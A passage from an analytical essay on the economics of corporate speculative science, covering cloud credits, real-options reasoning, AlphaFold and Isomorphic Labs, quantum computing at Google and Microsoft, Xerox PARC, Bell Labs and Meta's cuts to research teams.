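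A company can solve this problem by keeping its model on one cloud, but it gives up some of the scientific use and publicity that an open release would bring. It doesn't always sell much computing either. In a beginners' tutorial for AlphaEvolve, Google has users test the candidate programs on their own machines, so they use the cloud only to generate the programs. For a harder problem, testing can cost far more than generating, and customers could run those tests anywhere.

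### Customers who would have come anyway

Academics may be a model's largest group of users, but they spend little. If each academic laboratory spent an extra $5,000 a year on a company's cloud, the company would need more than 13,000 laboratories to reach $67 million in one year. Seven drug companies spending an extra $10 million each would also be enough.

Amazon said at the launch of Bio Discovery that 19 of the top 20 drug companies already used AWS for research, so the product could bring in only one new customer from that group. To gain more business from the other 19, Amazon would need them to spend more on AWS than they otherwise would, perhaps by moving work from a rival's cloud or starting projects that used to be too difficult. A company can't tell from a list of well-known users which of these has happened.

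The CMA found in July 2025 that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, and that access to AI models had so far done little to increase demand for other cloud services. It expected both effects to grow. The findings predate the general release of Amazon's and Microsoft's new services. They also cover cloud customers in general, so they may not apply to biologists, who might choose a cloud for access to one model.

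A more basic difficulty with using recruitment to justify speculative science is that a cloud company may be able to attract customers with a convenient collection of other people's models, without discovering anything itself. Bio Discovery gives customers models from outside suppliers, including Apheris and Boltz, and Braket does the same with quantum computers. A company's own research adds to recruitment only if it produces something that customers want and other suppliers can't match. AlphaEvolve may qualify, although the free CodeEvolve system already does some of the same work.

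### From credits to paid use

Credits recruit customers more directly. A cloud company gives a customer a sum to spend on its services, usually within a time limit. Google has offered university staff up to $5,000 for research, but start-ups can get far more. The CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025) lists maximums of $150,000 from Microsoft, $350,000 from Google for AI start-ups, and $100,000 from Amazon, with up to $300,000 more for AI.

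The return on cloud credits depends on how many recipients become paying customers. If a company's margin is 30 per cent, $350,000 of credits costs it about $245,000 to provide, or less if the machines would otherwise have been idle. A start-up that stays has to spend about $817,000 of its own money before the company recovers that cost. If only one in five stays, each has to spend about $4.1 million to also cover the credits given to the four that left.

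Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't regularly publish the proportion of credit recipients who stay, so outsiders can't calculate the return. Interviews commissioned by the CMA show that some leave. Start-ups often used several clouds to collect credits from each, and some planned from the beginning to move on when the credits ran out. One had been with IBM for six months when Google persuaded it to move everything across by offering $300,000 of credits over two years. Another company could win that customer from Google in the same way.

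Other evidence suggests that the companies expect enough recipients to stay. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that large providers offered credits of up to several hundred thousand euros, some lasting years, mainly to start-ups and others with high potential for innovation. In *Avis n° 23-A-08* (2023), it doubted that every provider could do this profitably and warned that customers could become locked in. OVHcloud, a French rival that offers credits of its own, made a similar complaint to the CMA. The CMA decided that credits were not harming competition, partly because they were small compared with discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending, which were worth 10 to 15 times as much.

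University credits might bring in customers more slowly. A doctoral student who learns one company's tools may recommend them years later at a drug company. That is plausible, but to check it, the cloud company would have to follow students for a decade and still guess which tools they would have chosen without the credits.

### The cost of leaving

The CMA found that less than 1 per cent of customers change clouds each year. At 1 per cent a year, about 90 per cent would still be there after ten years, so a new customer is worth much more than its first year's bill. But the figure covers all customers, and those who came for free credits may be quicker to leave. Some customers also stay because they are satisfied.

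Customers who want to leave a cloud face two main obstacles. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" for moving data out, and engineers have to rewrite programs and learn new tools because each cloud works differently. Biology can create a lot of data to move. AWS charges users of HealthOmics, its service for genetic data, by how much they store. Bio Discovery customers can also use past experiments to train private models, which gives them another reason to stay. Those who cancel can easily come back because Amazon moves them to a free plan and keeps their projects available, according to AWS's *Your comprehensive guide to antibody design and optimization*.

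Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 a year on cloud services and stores a million gigabytes with its provider. A rival offers the same service for 10 per cent less, which would save the laboratory $50,000 a year. Assuming the current provider charges an egress fee of 5 cents per gigabyte to move data out, the transfer would cost $50,000. Two engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, would need six months to adapt the laboratory's programs, adding another $300,000. The move would take seven years to pay for itself, or six without the egress fee.

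These costs also make it harder to attract customers, since most of the customers a company wants already use a rival's cloud. A free model would have to be worth more to the laboratory than the $350,000 cost of moving, unless the laboratory could use the new cloud for one project and leave everything else where it was. This may be why companies concentrate on newcomers. *Cloud services market study final report*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that providers competed mainly for customers who were moving to the cloud for the first time.

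Regulators are trying to make switching easier. EU law will ban egress fees for switching clouds from January 2027, and IBM told the CMA that it would stop charging them to EU customers who switch, as the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records. In the UK, Amazon and Microsoft agreed in 2026 to make it cheaper and easier to use more than one cloud, according to the law firm Steptoe. In the laboratory example, most of the cost of switching is engineers' time, so ending the fees alone would change little. If companies also make their systems work together better, a good scientific service will attract customers from rivals more easily, but the company will have to keep the service good to retain them.

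## Small chances of very large products

Companies also fund science because it might lead to a new product that pays for everything, although nobody can yet say what the product will be or when it will arrive. This income would be a direct return on the finding, whereas a cloud company that gives away a scientific model hopes to earn money from something else. In the condition for going ahead, the direct return is part of the share of the total value that the firm keeps. A 1 per cent chance of keeping $5 billion counts as $50 million.

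A simple average like this undervalues some projects, because a company rarely has to commit all the money at the start. It can pay for a small study and decide later whether to pay for more. Option value is the value of having that choice. The economist Stewart Myers named these opportunities "real options" in 1977, after the financial contracts that let an investor buy a share at a fixed price but don't require it.

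### The right to stop

Suppose a study costs $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of showing promise. If it does, the company can spend another $500 million on development, which has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a product worth $5 billion to the company. If the study shows no promise, development would certainly fail.

The calculation starts with the second decision. Half of $5 billion is $2.5 billion, and subtracting the $500 million for development leaves $2 billion. The company has a 10 per cent chance of reaching that decision, so the chance is worth $200 million. Subtracting the $20 million the company pays for it leaves an expected value of $180 million.

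If the company had to commit the full $520 million in advance, it would still have only a 5 per cent chance of a product. That chance is worth $250 million, so the expected value would be minus $270 million. The right to stop is worth $450 million, because it saves the company $500 million in nine cases out of ten.

| Outcome, with the right to stop | Chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The study shows no promise | 90% | −$20 million |
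| The study shows promise, but development fails | 5% | −$520 million |
| The product succeeds | 5% | +$4,480 million |

The company loses money 19 times out of 20. In general:

expected value = chance of promise × (chance of success × value to the firm − cost of development) − cost of the study

With these figures, the study is worth doing if its chance of showing promise is above 1 per cent. Delay weakens the case. If development starts after five years, the product brings in revenue after 15 years, and the company could earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere, the expected value falls from $180 million to about $35 million.

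The $5 billion also has to be what the company itself will receive. If it is the value to everyone, and the company keeps 15 per cent, a successful product brings in $750 million. A 50 per cent chance of that is worth $375 million, which is less than the $500 million cost of development, so the company would never start the second stage and the option would be worthless. Being able to stop therefore does not solve the problem Nelson and Arrow described.

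### Why a wide range of businesses helps

The chance to use unexpected findings is worth more to a firm with what Nelson called "fingers in many pies". Suppose a $20 million study has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing something promising for any one line of business. A company with one business has an expected loss of $10 million on the study. A company with ten unrelated businesses has an almost 5 per cent chance that at least one of them can use the result, for an expected gain of about $78 million.

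Akcigit and colleagues found that French firms tended to spend about 3 cents more on basic research per euro of applied research for each additional broad industry they were in, an increase equal to half the average for single-industry firms. The link was weaker when they counted narrow industries, many of which are closely related, so variety seems to matter. The link was stronger when they used firms' past ownership structures to help separate cause from effect.

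These results show where firms spend money, but not whether the spending is profitable. The estimate that firms fail to capture 68 per cent of the benefits to other industries is also uncertain, since a 2017 version of the study by Akcigit and colleagues put the share at 89 per cent.

A company can also enter a new business after it makes a discovery, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did with drugs. This is much harder for a small firm. Suppose the accounting software company's number theorists have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a promising new method of encryption. The company could then spend $30 million on development for a 50 per cent chance of a product worth $200 million. The expected value of development, after its cost, would be $70 million, so a 1 per cent chance of it is worth $700,000 a year. If the company has not already included this $700,000 in the $6 million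 it expects from the group's findings, it still has to justify $1 million of the group's cost.

The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can check the 1 per cent. At 2.4 per cent, the same calculation would have covered the whole $1.7 million that had remained. No manager could tell those two probabilities apart in advance, so an executive who wants to keep the group can choose whichever one justifies the cost.

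### AlphaFold's cost and what Google gave away

AlphaFold is a good recent example of research that showed promise. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape by experiment could take a year or more. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which researchers predict protein shapes that have not yet been published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists informally treat a score of about 90 as equal to an experimental result.

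DeepMind did not reveal what AlphaFold 2 cost to train. VentureBeat estimated $688,128 a week by assuming 128 of Google's TPU chips at $32 an hour each. That is probably too high, because DeepMind described using 128 processor cores, or about 16 of the devices Google rented out. At the same price, 16 devices would cost about $86,000 a week, and training took a few weeks. A blog post by miangoaren, *How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?*, gives a similar total of $150,000 to $200,000 for OpenFold, an independent copy.

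These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries. If 20 people worked on AlphaFold for four years at $600,000 each a year, they would have cost $48 million, hundreds of times as much as the final training run. Even so, AlphaFold cost far less than developing a drug.

Google then gave away most of the direct value. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold's free database of over 200 million predicted structures. It also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind supported, linking use of AlphaFold 2 to an increase of over 40 per cent in researchers' submissions of new protein structures. AlphaFold brought Google prestige, including the 2024 Nobel Prize, but little direct revenue, and releasing it free reportedly caused friction inside the company (Scientific American, *DeepMind broke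 up the AlphaFold team*).

### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet is trying to make a product from this work through Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs. In the example, AlphaFold would be the study and Isomorphic the development stage.

| Drug company | Agreement | Paid at the start | Possible later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion |
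| Novartis | January 2024, expanded in 2025 | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion in the original deal |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | – | – |
| MSD | November 2026 | – | – |

Isomorphic Labs (2024) described the first two deals as worth nearly $3 billion, excluding any royalties on drug sales. Less than 3 per cent of that was paid up front. BioSpace's *Lilly, Novartis Sign AI Partnership with Alphabet’s Isomorphic* adds that Novartis would pay some of the research costs. The rest depends on reaching agreed milestones, so the drug companies also hold options. They paid a small amount to start and can avoid most of the bill if the research fails.

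Isomorphic has raised far more from investors: $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Jensen (2026) reported in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the last two were the largest investments in any biotechnology company that year. When Isomorphic announced the last round, it had an estimated value of $50 billion and had still not begun a clinical trial, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

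Hassabis had said that AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He later said he "misspoke" and had meant tests that come before trials in people, according to Quartz (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from such tests in cancer and immune disease. It did not publish the data with the announcement or say which drug it would test first, as MoveTheNeedle.news noted in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Even if human trials start promptly, most of the risk will remain, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market.

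On paper, Alphabet has already done very well. Even a 10 per cent stake in a $50 billion company would be worth $5 billion, about 100 times the assumed cost of AlphaFold's staff. Other investors are also paying for much of the development, so Alphabet shares the possible gains and losses with them. But the $50 billion reflects investors' hopes, and nobody has yet sold a drug that Isomorphic designed.

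It is also unclear how much of that value comes from AlphaFold 2, which any drug company could use for free. Isomorphic's advantage more likely comes from its staff and the tools it has kept private. In February 2026 it reported that its own system placed small molecules correctly about half the time in the hardest cases, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3, which it had developed with Google DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 worked as an option should, by giving the company people, experience and a reason for investors to believe in it. Alphabet could gain from being early without keeping the finding secret.

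### Quantum computing at Google

Quantum computing is a much longer bet. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. A large one could help chemists by calculating how electrons behave in molecules. The main obstacle is that heat, stray fields and other disturbances quickly corrupt qubits. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit, but this helps only if adding qubits removes more errors than it introduces.

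Google makes its qubits from superconducting circuits and has published a plan with six milestones, ending in a machine with a million physical qubits. The first milestone was a calculation that ordinary computers could not practically do. Google announced that it had reached this in 2019, although other researchers later found much faster ways to do the calculation on ordinary computers. The second was a logical qubit that made fewer errors as it grew. In December 2024 Google reported that on its 105-qubit Willow chip, the error rate fell by about half with each increase in the logical qubit's size.

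Neither Google nor Microsoft publishes a separate budget for quantum research. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, told The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the company planned to spend several billion dollars to build a useful machine by 2029. If the total is $3 billion and the chance of success is 10 per cent, the machine would have to be worth more than $30 billion to Google to justify committing the whole sum in advance. The milestones make the gamble more reasonable because Google can stop if it misses one, and outside physicists can judge whether each has been reached.

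### Microsoft's disputed qubits

Microsoft chose a riskier design, the topological qubit, that might need fewer qubits to correct errors. It would spread its information between the two ends of a very thin superconducting wire, so a disturbance at one end could not destroy it. The design depends on quantum states called Majorana zero modes, which physicists have found very hard to identify because ordinary defects in a wire can look much the same.

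The company has worked on the idea for about 20 years. In 2018 a team at Delft that included Microsoft researchers reported strong evidence for these states in *Nature*, but retracted the paper in 2021 after other physicists found that it had left out data that did not fit. Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1 in February 2025 and said that useful quantum computers were now years away instead of decades. In a published review file, *Nature*'s editors wrote that the accompanying paper was not evidence that the device contained Majorana zero modes.

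Microsoft uses the topological gap protocol to look for the right state. Software varies the voltage and magnetic field applied to a wire, measures how current passes through it, and marks the settings at which the measurements match the theory. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued in 2025 that the result could change with the range of data analyzed, and that the researchers had used different definitions for simulations and real devices. Microsoft defended the protocol and its results.

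In June 2026 Microsoft announced Majorana 2, a quantum chip that it claimed was 1,000 times more reliable than the first. It said the new chip's qubits kept their state for an average of 20 seconds, compared with milliseconds in conventional chips (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*). Some experts answered that the first chip had never worked (Howlett 2026, *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*). Three weeks later *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg, who argued that Microsoft's breakthrough rested on a false foundation (TechNews 2026, *《自然》刊載物理學家新論文，質疑微軟的量子運算主張*).

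Microsoft aims to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, according to Открытые системы's *Ученые высказали новые сомнения в квантовом прорыве Microsoft* (2026). Qubits that last 20 seconds could be useful whatever the physics behind them, but their long life alone does not prove that they are topological.

The dispute also matters to the economic argument, because in the worked example the company learns for certain whether the $20 million study has shown promise. If experts can't agree whether Microsoft has made what it set out to make, its managers can't reliably judge when to spend more and when to stop. Neither Google nor Microsoft had a quantum product by late 2026 that came close to repaying billions of dollars, but Google had better evidence that it was on the way to one.

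### Xerox PARC

Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 to study the office of the future. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer that came to have windows, icons and a mouse. They also developed the laser printer and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers.

Companies other than Xerox made most of the money from personal computing. In 1979 Xerox let Apple's engineers see PARC's work, and Apple let Xerox buy 100,000 of its shares for $1 million in return. Those shares were worth about $17.6 million when Apple went public a year later, a small fraction of what the Macintosh went on to earn. Xerox's own office computer, the Star, went on sale in 1981 for more than $16,000 and sold poorly. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, had already left PARC to found the networking company 3Com, and two other researchers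 left in 1982 to found Adobe.

The laser printer did much better for Xerox. Gary Starkweather began work on it at another Xerox laboratory, where his managers discouraged him, and he moved to PARC to continue. Xerox launched its first large laser printer in 1977, and the business brought in billions of dollars, more than repaying the entire cost of PARC. Starkweather's machine used much of the technology inside a copier, and Xerox already had salespeople and repair staff for customers who printed a great deal, but it had nothing similar for selling cheap computers.

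Henry Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom studied companies that left Xerox with its technology, and found in 2002 that the successful ones had come to do business very differently from Xerox. The same ideas might have earned very little inside Xerox, so it is misleading to count the later profits of Apple and Microsoft as money that Xerox lost. PARC supports the argument from large products, since one invention paid for the rest, but it also supports Nelson's condition that the firm must be in a business that can use what it finds.

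### Successes are easier to remember

Nylon, the laser printer and AlphaFold are famous because they worked. Judging a gamble only by its winners is survivorship bias, which is a serious danger here because, if the argument is right, nearly all projects will fail.

Suppose 1,000 companies each pay for a $20 million study, and only 0.5 per cent of the studies show promise. Five companies then spend another $500 million each, and two or three of them end up with a product worth $5 billion. Together, the 1,000 companies can expect to lose about $10 billion. Yet anyone who looked for examples would find two or three big successes and very little about the other companies.

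Defenders can reply that a few failures, or even hundreds, do not refute the argument either. The right test is to compare everything a laboratory spent with everything it earned. PARC passes because of the laser printer. DeepMind is harder to judge. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and AlphaFold was one of many projects, but Google has also used DeepMind's work in its data centres and in Gemini, and those benefits count too. Even this test is biased towards survivors if people apply it only to famous laboratories. The citation studies by Arora and colleagues are less prone to this bias because they cover thousands of companies, including many whose research came to nothing. However, they measure average effects and can miss the rare product that pays for everything else.

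### Projects that carry on too long

The calculation assumes that the company stops funding a study when it shows no promise. In practice, managers may not want to admit a mistake, the researchers' jobs depend on the study continuing, and a scientist can nearly always suggest one more experiment.

In the worked example, the company wastes $500 million each time it wrongly goes ahead. If it does so after 40 per cent of the unpromising studies, the average waste is $180 million, which cancels the entire expected gain. Microsoft's long pursuit of topological qubits could be this kind of mistake or patience with a difficult problem, and the two look alike until the project ends.

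A company can reduce the danger by choosing a clear test before it begins. John Moult, who co-founded the protein contest, said DeepMind had picked a problem that would let it "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and Scientific American found that outside biologists thought this reasonable because the team had largely achieved its goal. But it is easier to end a project that has won a Nobel Prize than one that has failed, so Foghorn is a better example. This was an attempt by Alphabet's X laboratory to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but X ended the project in 2016 after working out that the fuel would remain too expensive for years.

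### Waiting to buy a start-up

A cautious company could let others pay for the studies and buy whichever start-up succeeds. In the example, a project that has shown promise is worth $2 billion before development. Doing the study itself gives the company an expected $180 million. If a start-up would do the same study and has the same 10 per cent chance, waiting gives:

10% × ($2 billion − price of the start-up)

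Waiting to buy the start-up is better only if the price is below $200 million. If other companies are bidding, a start-up worth $2 billion is unlikely to sell for a tenth of that. Waiting looks better if the company's own researchers are worse than the start-up's, or if the company would be slow to end its own failing projects.

The plan also depends on someone else paying for the early work. DeepMind was a start-up that had trouble raising enough money, and Peter Thiel, one of its first backers, had stopped investing by late 2012, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, years before AlphaFold existed, and then let Hassabis "pursue more or less whatever he liked", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

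Google therefore bought DeepMind when it was still a promising group of researchers, and then funded its speculative science. If Google had waited until AlphaFold 2 won the contest in 2020, it would have had to pay much more, assuming DeepMind had found the money to get that far without Google.

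## Sceptical explanations, and what firms cut

Google funded Hassabis for years before AlphaFold existed. That may have been a long-term investment, or Google's founders may simply have liked the work and had the money to pay for it.

The same doubt applies to the accounting software company, which still can't justify the last $1 million a year that its number theorists cost. Suppose its founder studied number theory, owns 15 per cent of the shares and controls most of the votes. Her share of that $1 million is $150,000, and the other shareholders pay the remaining $850,000. She may think $150,000 a year is a fair price for the pleasure of employing mathematicians, and the other shareholders can't outvote her.

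Sceptics explain such spending by spare cash, by protected profits, or by managers who decide first and look for reasons later.

### Spare cash and secure control

The economist Michael Jensen set out the argument about spare cash in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is the money left over after a company has funded every project that should earn more than its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would be better off if the company paid this money to them, but managers often prefer to spend it because running a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

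Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had a great deal of cash after the price rises of the 1970s, just as demand was falling. Many oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration, and Mobil bought Montgomery Ward, a chain of department stores. Share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration, whereas they tended to rise when companies in other industries announced more investment.

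Jensen thought the threat of a takeover would restrain wasteful managers. That threat does little to restrain Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta, or Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the votes at Alphabet. They could spend shareholders' money on science they admired.

But secure control also helps companies make sound investments. A founder whom nobody can remove can wait 15 years for a return, while a hired manager may have to show results in three. So the fact that founder-controlled companies fund science doesn't show that the money is wasted.

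### Bell Labs and the 1956 consent decree

For most of the twentieth century AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Regulators set its prices to cover its costs, including much of the research at Bell Labs, plus a return on its capital. Suppose the research cost $100 million a year and the company served 50 million telephones. An extra $2 a year per telephone would pay for it, and customers had no other company to switch to.

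In the late 1960s Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with PhDs, according to Arora and colleagues' history of American corporate laboratories. Its former staff include 14 Nobel Prize winners.

Bell Labs also helped AT&T politically. In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, opposed a break-up. The case ended in 1956 with a court-enforced settlement called a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free and stay out of almost every business except regulated communications.

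After that, AT&T could keep very little of the value of discoveries useful outside telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the free licences led to a lasting increase in invention by other companies, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. AT&T kept funding physics anyway, as sceptics would expect if telephone customers were paying for the research and it gave the government a reason to leave the monopoly alone.

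Ordinary business reasons could also explain AT&T's research. The company could use a better switch or cable throughout its national network, so it kept much of the value of discoveries about communication. Transistors, lasers and optical fibres were all useful there. Arora and colleagues add that antitrust pressure pushed large companies towards research by limiting their other ways to grow.

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 and put most of Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, stopped doing basic physics in 2008. The timing supports the idea that the monopoly's protected profits had paid for the science. But laboratories also shrank at companies that had never had a regulated monopoly, so lost protection can't be the only cause.

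### Reasons found after the decision

The accounting software company has now credited its number theorists with seven benefits, which together cover $3 million of the $4 million shortfall. Each figure is defensible, but the company looked for benefits after it had hired the group, and it put much less effort into looking for costs, such as the time managers spend supervising mathematicians. An executive who searches this way for long enough can justify almost any project.

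Famous examples also seem to shape managers' opinions of research. Arora and colleagues write that the success of Du Pont and General Electric led other companies to build laboratories. By the 1980s the memory of Du Pont's success was fading, and Xerox had become the standard example of a company that failed to profit from its own inventions. Neither example was much evidence of what research would return at a different company.

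A reason that someone thinks of after a decision can still be true. To test whether it affects later decisions, a company could write down the benefit it expects before spending the money, measure that benefit, and see whether the budget changes with it. If the number theorists stopped attracting engineers to the company and their budget stayed the same, recruiting engineers was probably not why the company employed them.

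### What a cut reveals

Companies rarely publish the reasoning behind a research budget, but outsiders can often see what they give up when money or staff are short.

| Explanation | When a company would cut speculative science |
|---|---|
| Sound business case | When the benefits shrink, or the researchers become more valuable elsewhere |
| Spare cash | When money is short, or the people who admired the science lose control |
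| Protected profits and goodwill | When competition arrives, or a political threat passes |
| Reasons found afterwards | At times unrelated to the benefits it has claimed |

A company that runs short of cash may also cut research that would have been profitable, because lenders are reluctant to accept half-finished science as security.

A layoff is stronger evidence than a reassignment that managers doubt the returns from research. Suppose a team of 12 costs $7 million a year and brings in $10 million of indirect returns. If the only alternative is to dismiss the team, a company with enough cash should keep it, because the researchers bring in more than they cost. But if the same people would add $30 million a year to a product, the company should move them, even though the research was paying for itself. A reassignment therefore shows only that managers expect more from the new work.

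### The decline of science in American companies

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) examined whether publicly traded American companies had retreated from science between 1980 and 2007. Their paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?*, matched 1,014 such companies, each with at least one patent, to 312,000 scientific papers by employees. It was the working paper behind their 2018 study of market value.

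| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publishing in a given year | 30% (1980) | About 10% (2007) |
| Companies patenting in a given year | 20% (1980) | Just under 30% (2007) |
| Rise in market value linked to 10% more papers | 0.7% (1980) | 0.2% (2007) |
| Rise in market value linked to 10% more patents | 0.6% (1980) | 1.7% (2007) |
| Rise in takeover price linked to 10% more papers | 1.6% (earlier deals) | None detectable (later deals) |

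Newer companies that had never done much science account for only part of the decline. Companies that stayed in the sample for at least 20 years also published less for each dollar of research and development (R&D). Yet the average company did not cut its total R&D spending as a share of sales, so it was moving money from science to development. According to Brookings, basic research's share of private R&D fell by about half between 1989 and 2007.

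The takeover figures come from 29,752 deals, but they are less certain than that number suggests because only 971 of the companies bought had published a paper. Arora and colleagues also followed the scientists after each takeover. After deals up to 1996, the scientists kept publishing at about the same rate. After deals from 1997 to 2004, their output over the next three years fell by about a third of the average.

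Science seems to have stayed useful to companies. Their patents kept citing scientific papers at the same rate, and the cited papers were as recent as before. The title compares patents, which companies still wanted, to golden eggs, and scientific ability to the goose.

### Whether companies were only publishing less

Companies might have done as much science as ever and kept more of it secret. Arora and colleagues rejected this explanation for two reasons. Secretive companies would mainly hold back applied research, since it is closest to their products. But papers in basic journals declined, while papers in applied journals held steady. And companies that still valued scientific ability should have kept paying for it in takeovers.

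The journal evidence is more convincing, although the researchers could match only about 40 per cent of the papers to a database that classifies journals in this way. The takeover evidence is weaker because start-ups may also have become more secretive. If so, their papers would have become a poorer guide to the quality of their scientists, and buyers might have ignored the papers while still paying for the scientists.

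### What the decline means for the sceptics

Arora and colleagues linked the decline to foreign competition and to companies narrowing their range of businesses. In industries where imports from China grew fastest, companies published less and spent less on research, buildings and equipment, but patented more. The companies that narrowed their range most also reduced their publishing most, which fits Nelson's argument about "fingers in many pies".

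Neither factor explains the whole decline. It began well before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the average company's sales became only slightly more concentrated over the period. Leakage to rivals may explain some of the rest.

Foreign competition could have reduced corporate science by using up spare cash, which would fit Jensen's argument. Arora and colleagues considered whether corporate science was a relic of a time when large companies could afford waste. If companies had mainly been cutting waste, the remaining science should have been better on average and investors should have valued it more, but they valued it less. This suggests that the returns to science had shrunk, although the study's associations can't prove the cause.

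The researchers also found a similar decline at European companies. It was about as fast at private companies as at public ones, so pressure from stock-market investors is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Publishing by German companies

A study of listed companies can miss research that has moved to other firms. Krieger, Pellens and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Firms Withdrawing From Basic Research?* (2020) by using a database of nearly every firm in Germany. They found 1,584 firms that published at least one journal article between 2008 and 2016.

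The total stayed between about 4,700 and 5,000 articles in most years. It dipped to 4,185 during the financial crisis and soon recovered. But the number of firms publishing in a given year fell from over 700 to under 600, mostly because high-technology manufacturers and knowledge-intensive service companies stopped publishing. The average publishing firm's output therefore rose from roughly seven articles a year to eight.

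These results are compatible with a decline in the United States, because they cover a later period and count all articles, whereas the American study measured articles relative to research spending. The small dip during the crisis suggests that German firms did not cut science first when money was short, though many articles from those years must have reported earlier work.

The German evidence, however, points to growing secrecy. German firms published 1.7 basic articles for every applied one in 2008 and 2.6 in 2016. By the reasoning of Arora and colleagues, growing secrecy would shift publishing away from applied journals in this way. Krieger and colleagues suggest secrecy as one explanation and more joint work with universities as another. They also describe a study of IBM, where publications fell from 1989 because the company had changed how it rewarded inventors.

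Krieger and colleagues left out conference papers, a main outlet for computer science. Their study is therefore a better guide to German engineering and chemical companies than to companies like Google and Meta.

### Meta's protein team

In spring 2023 Meta laid off about a dozen researchers who had built ESMFold, which predicted protein structures up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurately. The Financial Times revealed the project's closure that August, and The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* concluded that Meta saw no business in the work. The layoffs were part of Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", in which the company cut more than 20,000 jobs.

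Twelve researchers at $600,000 each would have cost $7.2 million a year, plus computing. Meta made a profit of about $23 billion in 2022, so it could easily have kept them. Either its managers thought the indirect returns were worth less than the cost, or they never estimated those returns.

Around the end of 2023, Meta began work on Open Molecules 2025, which probably cost it a little over $6 million and was no more likely than a protein model to lead to a Meta product. Meta may have treated the two differently because the molecular calculations could run on idle ordinary servers, while a protein model needs AI chips. Different managers may also have made the decisions at different times without anyone comparing them.

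Other investors saw more promise in protein research. Goldman (2024) reported in *Meta axed his AI biology research team* that Alexander Rives, the team's former leader, had raised $142 million for a start-up called EvolutionaryScale. In November 2025 the start-up joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, and Rives became Biohub's head of science. His team has since produced a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

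The case fits poorly with the idea that founders use company money to pay for science they admire. Zuckerberg evidently admired this kind of biology, and he had enough votes to keep it at Meta, where other shareholders would have borne most of the cost. Instead, Meta dropped the work, and his philanthropy later paid for it.

### Meta's FAIR laboratory

Meta's main laboratory for open-ended work was Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), which Yann LeCun founded in 2013. By April 2025 some insiders thought the lab was "dying a slow death", while Meta called the changes "a new beginning" (Goldman, 2025, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*).

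That October Meta confirmed that it would cut about 600 AI jobs, CTech reported. The cuts affected product and infrastructure teams as well as FAIR, so the total doesn't measure how much science Meta gave up. Meta was prioritising TBD Lab, a new group working towards "superintelligence". It had spent $14.3 billion in June on a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, so it was clearly not short of money. In November Fortune (2025) covered reports that LeCun planned to leave.

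Zuckerberg's control of Meta let him make a much larger gamble. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's bet of more than $100 billion on AI, which Meta's finance chief warned would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if it failed. As the sceptics would expect, a founder with secure control followed his enthusiasm, but the money went to models and products while FAIR shrank.

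Meta still had a senior research post in June 2026, when it appointed Dawn Song vice-president of AI research. She wants agents that are "economically valuable", according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). That goal is much closer to a product than FAIR's original purpose, and it is unclear how much of the laboratory's open-ended work remains.

### DeepMind reassigns AlphaFold's authors

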